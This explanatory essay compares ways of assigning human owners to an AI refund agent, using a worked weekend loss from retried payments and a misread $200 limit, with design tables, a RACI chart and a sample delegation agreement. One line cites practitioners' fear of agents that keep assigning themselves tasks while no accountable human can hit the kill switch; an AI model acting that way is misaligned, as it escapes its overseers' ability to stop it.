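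Companies can test AI agents more extensively than NASA could test spacecraft or the Royal Air Force could test the effects of a fuel leak on its Nimrod aircraft. A company can give a copy of its refund agent 10,000 invented customers, connect it to a payment system that moves no money, and break that system on purpose. But someone still has to decide the correct refund total for each invented customer. If that person also mistakenly thought the limit was $200 per payment, the tests would all pass despite the error.

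## Which dual-owner designs close which gaps?

A company that wants two owners for an agent has to decide how they will share responsibility. The owners could each take half of the duties, both be required to approve every launch, or both be accountable for the whole agent. Each arrangement makes some failures less likely and leaves others as likely as before.

### How a dual-owner scheme can fail

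Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, describes several weaknesses in the way organisations hand out duties. Someone may have a duty without knowing it, for example, or without the power to carry it out. For an AI agent with two owners, the main failures are these:

1. A task belongs to nobody. Sommerville finds this most common where designers thought only about what normally happens, so nobody knows who should deal with an exception.
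2. The owners understand a rule differently, as with the $200 refund limit.
3. The accountable person can't stop the agent. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents that keep giving themselves tasks while no clear human owner can hit the "kill switch".
4. A warning reaches the wrong owner. A rise in refunds means little to an engineer who can't tell which refunds are genuine.
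5. The owners disagree, and neither reports to the other.
6. A named owner leaves, or is on a plane when something goes wrong.

Giving every task an owner isn't enough to prevent these gaps. Sommerville and his colleagues watched how a British hospital found beds for new patients. An admissions secretary assigned beds using a database, and ward nurses updated the database when a patient left. Both tasks had owners, but the database was rarely accurate. The nurses put patient care first and often updated it late. Sometimes they deliberately left an empty bed marked as occupied so that a patient waiting for a planned operation wouldn't lose it. The manager in charge of bed allocation couldn't order them to stop, because nurses reported to a different part of the hospital.

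The hospital coped because the bed manager knew the database had errors. When it showed no free beds, she rang the wards or walked round looking for one, and she didn't consider the errors a problem. Nobody made similar checks for the refund agent at the weekend.

### Five designs compared

A company could choose among at least five designs:

- One owner answers for everything.
- Two owners have separate domains, as in the original refund story.
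- Two owners must both approve, either at launch or for each payment.
- A lead owner answers for the whole agent, and a technical owner can veto a launch.
- Two owners each answer for the whole agent, as two bankers in Britain may do when they share a senior function.

The table shows what becomes of each failure under each design.

| Failure | One owner | Separate domains | Two approvals | Lead and technical veto | Both answer for the whole |
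|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task belongs to nobody | No, the owner has it | Likely | Likely after launch | No, the lead has it | No, both have it |
| They understand a rule differently | Possible between the owner and the staff | Likely | Likely if both sign the same vague words | Less likely if the technical owner must ask | Less likely, since each has a reason to ask |
| The accountable person can't stop the agent | Only if the owner has no off switch | Common | Common | Only if the lead has no off switch | Only if one of them has no off switch |
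| A warning reaches the wrong owner | No, but nobody else may see it | Likely | Likely | Possible if the lead can't interpret it | No, but each may leave it to the other |
| The owners disagree | Can't happen | Their boss decides | The launch waits | The veto wins | Their boss decides |
| A named owner leaves | Nobody is left | Half the agent has no owner | Approvals stop | The lead or the veto is missing | The other can carry on |

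Most of these entries rest on reasoning, because nobody appears to have tested the designs against one another. Some follow from how the design works, such as a single owner having nobody to disagree with. A few have indirect evidence. The studies of nurses' double-checks support the doubts about two approvals, and the bystander experiments support the doubts about alerts that go to both owners. In the hospital bed case, separate domains worked badly, but that was in one hospital and involved no AI.

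### The refund agent under each design

With a single owner, the outcome depends a lot on who it is. The head of customer service would have intended the limit to be $200 per customer, but would still have needed an engineer to build it, and the engineer could have misread it as the platform team did. The head of the platform team would have been more likely to prevent the loss with idempotency keys, but that team forgot them in the original story. Either way, the company would have known on Monday whom to question.

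In the original story, the owners had separate domains, so the platform team had to answer for the retries and nobody had to answer for the mismatched limit.

Two approvals at launch would probably have changed little, since both owners could have signed a page that said "$200" while meaning different things. Having both owners approve each payment wouldn't have helped much either, because all 900 refunds were genuine and the software sent the duplicates after the point where the owners would have approved the refunds. At a minute per person per refund, the two owners would have spent a total of 30 hours approving payments they should have approved anyway. This design might have prevented the loss by accident, if the owners didn't work weekends and the payment system was working again by Monday. IMDA recommends a similar default, in which the agent may not act when its human supervisors are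 unreachable. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject something and how long they take, because quick reviews and few rejections can indicate rubber-stamping.

A veto alone would have failed because the platform head saw nothing to object to. If the company had told the platform head to refuse any launch until a test showed what happens when a payment times out, the test would have revealed the triple payments and prevented the loss. Without such a rule, the company could only have attributed the loss to the lead owner.

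If each owner had answered for the whole agent, both would have had more reason to ask about the other's half, since neither could later blame the other for a problem there. The head of customer service might have asked what happens when a payment fails, which could have prevented the loss, but someone who has never heard of a retry may not think to ask. If neither had asked, the company could at least have held both responsible.

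None of these designs would have caught the loss early, because none of them puts anybody on watch on a Saturday.

| Design | The $144,000 loss | Delay | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Attributed; prevented only if the owner knows payments | Least | One person, who must learn the other half |
| Separate domains | Duplicates attributed, mismatch not | Little | Least |
| Two approvals at launch | Attributed to both | Each launch waits for the slower owner | Two reviews for each launch or change |
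| Two approvals for each payment | Attributed to both; prevented only by luck | Every customer waits | About 30 hours for 900 refunds |
| Lead and technical veto | Prevented if the veto holder must see a timeout test; otherwise attributed to the lead | One objection can hold up a launch | One full review and one technical one |
| Both answer for the whole | Possibly prevented; otherwise attributed to both | Decisions may need a conversation | Most, since two people must learn the whole agent |

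The costs are estimates too, but there is broad agreement that reviewing everything is too expensive. Project Management Institute's *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026) warns that most teams can't staff a legal review of every message an agent drafts, and recommends saving full review for riskier messages. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, has done this with its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, with an audit every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the rest.

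Sorting by risk works only if someone assesses the risk correctly, and almost any retailer would have put an $80 refund in the lowest tier.

### The case for a single named owner

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's development of nuclear propulsion, would have disliked most of these designs. Acquisition Talk's *Rickover’s concept of accountability differs from GAO* (2019) quotes his account of taking over the electrical section of the navy's Bureau of Ships before the Second World War. One man was in charge of design, another of production, a third of maintenance and a fourth of money, but design problems showed up in production, and production errors showed up in maintenance. Rickover put one man in charge of all four jobs for each area of equipment, so that he knew "exactly at whom to point" if anything went wrong.

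Rickover argues that problems cross the boundaries between functions, so the responsibility for them must too. This is a better argument than the usual complaint that shared responsibility lets people evade it. The refund limit is one such problem.

Technology companies have a similar idea. According to *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, by the software company GitLab, Apple coined that term for the one person ultimately accountable for a project. GitLab uses the term too, and its *Making Decisions* defends having a single decision-maker partly because it is faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, adds that the individual should never be an AI agent, because people can take accountability for their actions and machines can't.

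Others apply the argument to agent ownership. AvePoint's *From Prototype to Production* (2026) says that an agent needs one accountable owner with the authority to make decisions and the mandate to fund its operation, because a committee won't respond when an automated process fails at night. AvePoint sells governance software, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an academic proposal, also calls for a designated human owner for every AI identity, and insists that the owner be accountable in practice, not just named in a file.

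A single owner would seldom have both kinds of knowledge. Rickover's four jobs all concerned the same equipment, so a good engineer could plausibly learn them all. Refund policy and payment software have less in common. Sommerville would call the responsibility misassigned if the owner lacked the competence or resources to do the job. Authority is also a problem, because the head of customer service usually can't tell a platform engineer what to work on. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems", and a single owner who can't read the settings could easily become one.

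GitLab's version also frees the responsible individual from having to explain decisions to the people who gave advice, because too much explaining slows projects down or leads people to hide them. That may be fine for choosing a product feature, but the platform team needed an explanation of the $200. A rule that customer service owes nobody an explanation would make the mismatch more likely.

Several advocates of a single owner also reintroduce a second. AvePoint says an agent should also have a technical owner who understands how it runs and an operational owner for support and incidents. At GitLab, when a team builds a new feature, the product manager is the responsible individual for deciding its priority and the engineering manager for delivering it. These roles resemble a purpose owner and an integration owner. These advocates mostly want somebody to have the final say, and a design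 that pairs a lead owner with a technical veto nearly provides that.

Even Rickover's principle allows for more than one responsible person. He told Congress in 1961 that responsibility can reside only in a single individual, but also that if you share it, "your portion is not diminished" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*). Having two owners who are each responsible for the whole agent would be consistent with the second statement. The formal results on shared decisions don't require a single owner either, because a company can settle who is responsible for a harm without giving one person complete control.

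### Why a complete responsibility chart can leave out the interface

Many companies would try to solve the problem with a RACI chart. This is a table with tasks down the side and people along the top, and each letter stands for a role:

- Responsible people do the work.
- The Accountable person owns the result and answers for it.
- Consulted people give their views before the work is finished.
- Informed people hear about it afterwards.

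According to the Project Management Institute, the central rule is that every task has exactly one Accountable person. If two departments both claim or both avoid that role, the project's sponsor has to decide between them, preferably before an incident. The Institute would let an AI agent be Responsible for limited tasks but never Accountable.

A chart for the refund agent might look like this.

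| Task | Head of customer service | Head of the platform team | Payments engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the refund policy | A, R | I | I |
| Build the refund limit | I | A | R |
| Set up retries | I | A | R |
| Answer customers' complaints | A, R | I | |

Every row of the RACI chart has one accountable owner (A) and at least one responsible party (R), so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. But the chart has no row for checking that the limit matches the policy. People fill in a RACI chart from a list of tasks they have already thought of, and nothing in the finished chart would prompt anyone to add the missing row.

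The letters can also hide the problem. The head of customer service is only Informed about the limit. GitLab explains that Informed people get one-way communication, often after the task is complete, while Consulted people take part in a two-way exchange. *HADA* (2025), a proposed architecture for keeping AI decisions in line with business goals, has a similar arrangement in its sample chart for a loan-decision tool. One role is Accountable for setting the tool's target, and another for adjusting the tool to meet it. The first role is only Informed about the adjustment, so whoever chose the target might not learn how the tool meets it until the work is done. The chart is only an illustration, and a company could change the letters.

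For the refund agent, changing the I to a C on the second row would be an easy improvement. The platform team would have to consult customer service before finalizing the limit, although it might still ask the wrong question.

Companies don't always follow the rule of having one Accountable person. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a new policy goes live, and its chart makes both signers Accountable for that step. The two signatures serve a purpose because one signer defines the agent's objectives and the other audits the policy, though the Project Management Institute would expect the two to argue. Oddly, the same chart makes the business owner only Consulted about triggering the emergency stop. In an emergency, waiting for someone's opinion could be harmful.

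McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* makes a different criticism, that unclear roles under RACI lead to more meetings. It proposes giving the only votes to named "deciders", often just one person. That would settle a dispute about the limit, but the refund agent's owners didn't know they disagreed.

### A sample agreement for the refund agent

A short written agreement can cover what the chart leaves out. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, offers a template called a delegation contract, which is an internal record, not a legal document. It lists the agent's permitted and forbidden actions, the evidence it needs before acting, the conditions for referring a case to a person, and who may suspend the agent. An accountable manager and a business owner sign it. If the agent can act by itself, a technical reviewer and a risk reviewer sign too.

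Holmström illustrates the template with a billing help desk but doesn't test it. It has a field for financial limits, and somebody could fill that in with "$200" and collect four signatures. An agreement for the refund agent therefore needs to be more specific:

1. *Limit.* The agent may send one customer up to $200 in any 30 days without a person's review. Every payment request counts, including repeats and requests that got no answer. Example: a customer returns three $80 items in one weekend. The agent refunds two and passes the third to a person.
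2. *Retries.* If a request gets no answer, the software may send it once more, with the same idempotency key. If that gets no answer, a person takes over.
3. *Duplicate payments.* No customer receives two refunds for the same item. Before launch, the platform team makes a test system pay and then time out. Customer service writes down the correct totals first, and the teams compare them with the result. If a duplicate goes out anyway, the platform team finds the cause and customer service contacts the customer.
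4. *Alert.* If more than $2,500 leaves the refund account within an hour, the software alerts the customer service manager on call. After 15 minutes without a reply, it alerts the platform engineer on call.
5. *Stopping.* Either person on call may pause the agent without asking anyone. If neither responds within 30 minutes of the first alert, the software pauses it. Both teams must agree before it restarts.
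6. *Changes.* Neither team changes the instructions, the limit, the retry rule or the payment connection without telling the other and repeating the test.
7. *Everything else.* The head of customer service is the residual owner, and answers for anything that these clauses leave out or that the teams dispute. The residual owner may delay a launch or pause the agent, and can get advice from an engineer outside the platform team. A named deputy takes over if the residual owner is away or leaves.

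The first clause corrects a second ambiguity. "$200 per customer" is clearer than "$200", but it doesn't specify a period, and a limit that never resets would eventually send most loyal customers to a person. The clause includes an example because someone will probably find a third ambiguity, such as whether two people who share an account are one customer.

In the original story, the idempotency keys would have prevented all the duplicates, though staff would have come in on Monday to a queue of 900 unconfirmed refunds. If the payment company's system ignored the keys, the limit would have allowed one extra payment per customer, and the alert would have mattered. Suppose the refunds went out evenly over 48 hours. Genuine refunds would have cost $25 a minute and duplicates another $25, so the total would have passed $2,500 after 50 minutes. Even if nobody answered the alert, the software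 would have paused the agent 30 minutes later. The excess would have been

80 minutes × $25 = $2,000,

compared with $72,000 if the retailer had relied on the limit alone.

If the agent had sent every payment within ten minutes, no alert would have come soon enough. A ceiling that software enforces would have helped somewhat. IMDA describes one at Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the amount the agent may transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and special hardware blocks anything outside the director's terms. The director knows what the money is for and can set the limit without an engineer having to interpret it.

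However, a ceiling on total spending doesn't ensure that each customer is paid the right amount. The retailer expected to pay $72,000 and might have set the ceiling 10% higher, at $79,200. If the software had finished each customer's three payments before starting on the next, the agent would have reached the ceiling after 330 customers. It would have overpaid them by a total of $52,800 and left the other 570 with nothing.

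### What a residual owner needs

IF4IT's agent register template has something close to a residual owner. Besides the business owner and the technical owner, IF4IT recommends recording an "Accountable Individual", a single person ultimately answerable for the agent's conduct, and requires one for agents that deal with outsiders or have more autonomy. The template has a separate field for who may stop the agent, so a company could name someone else there and leave the Accountable Individual unable to halt it.

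*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a "Responsibility Anchor", a person or role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after everyone has done their work. The residual owner should also have this authority, because without it they could only respond after something went wrong.

The sample agreement gives the role to the head of customer service because Holmström argues that the manager of the work is closest to the consequences. The Project Management Institute similarly wants problems with an agent to go to the person accountable for the process it supports, not to a technical specialist by default. The role could reasonably go instead to the executive above both owners, who can give orders to either team. But the head of customer service is more likely than a distant executive to look closely at this agent. The role comes with the right to an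 outside engineer because the head of customer service may not understand what he or she sees.

A residual owner has a duty to look for unassigned tasks and is at fault if they never look. One who looks carefully and still misses a task has to explain the loss and help put it right but, like any other named owner, isn't automatically to blame.

### Does a third owner make things worse?

Appointing a third person to manage the gap between two owners seems to create two more gaps, because any pair of owners can misunderstand each other. With *n* owners there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four owners make six.

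This worry is realistic because many proposals add people. SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), written by an AvePoint executive, recommends an owner, a reviewer, an approver and an escalation lead for every agent. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) responds to the year's accidents in AI testing by proposing four roles for each test: a programme owner at the AI company, an environment owner at the evaluator, a security lead who can stop the test, and an incident lead. Each proposal has six pairs of roles, and the AAM/5C chart, with ten columns, has 45.

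The formula overstates the danger, since many pairs never have to agree on anything. An incident lead and a programme owner, for example, might speak once a year. But the objection does apply to an "interface owner" with a third list of tasks. If that person's job were to check limits, all three owners would have to agree on whether a retry rule counts as a limit, which would give the company a new boundary to dispute.

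A residual owner avoids this because the role covers every task that both lists omit. The sample agreement also gives the residual owner any task whose place is in dispute, so the task has an owner while the dispute is settled. If one of the two existing owners takes the role, the company still has two people and one pair.

This reasoning shows only that somebody answers for each task. That person may still lack the knowledge to notice a missing task, and the residual owner could misread "$200" as easily as anyone else. Adding a reviewer to check the residual owner's reading would restart the regress. A worked example is more useful, because two people who disagree about what "$200" means will write different totals for the same customer.
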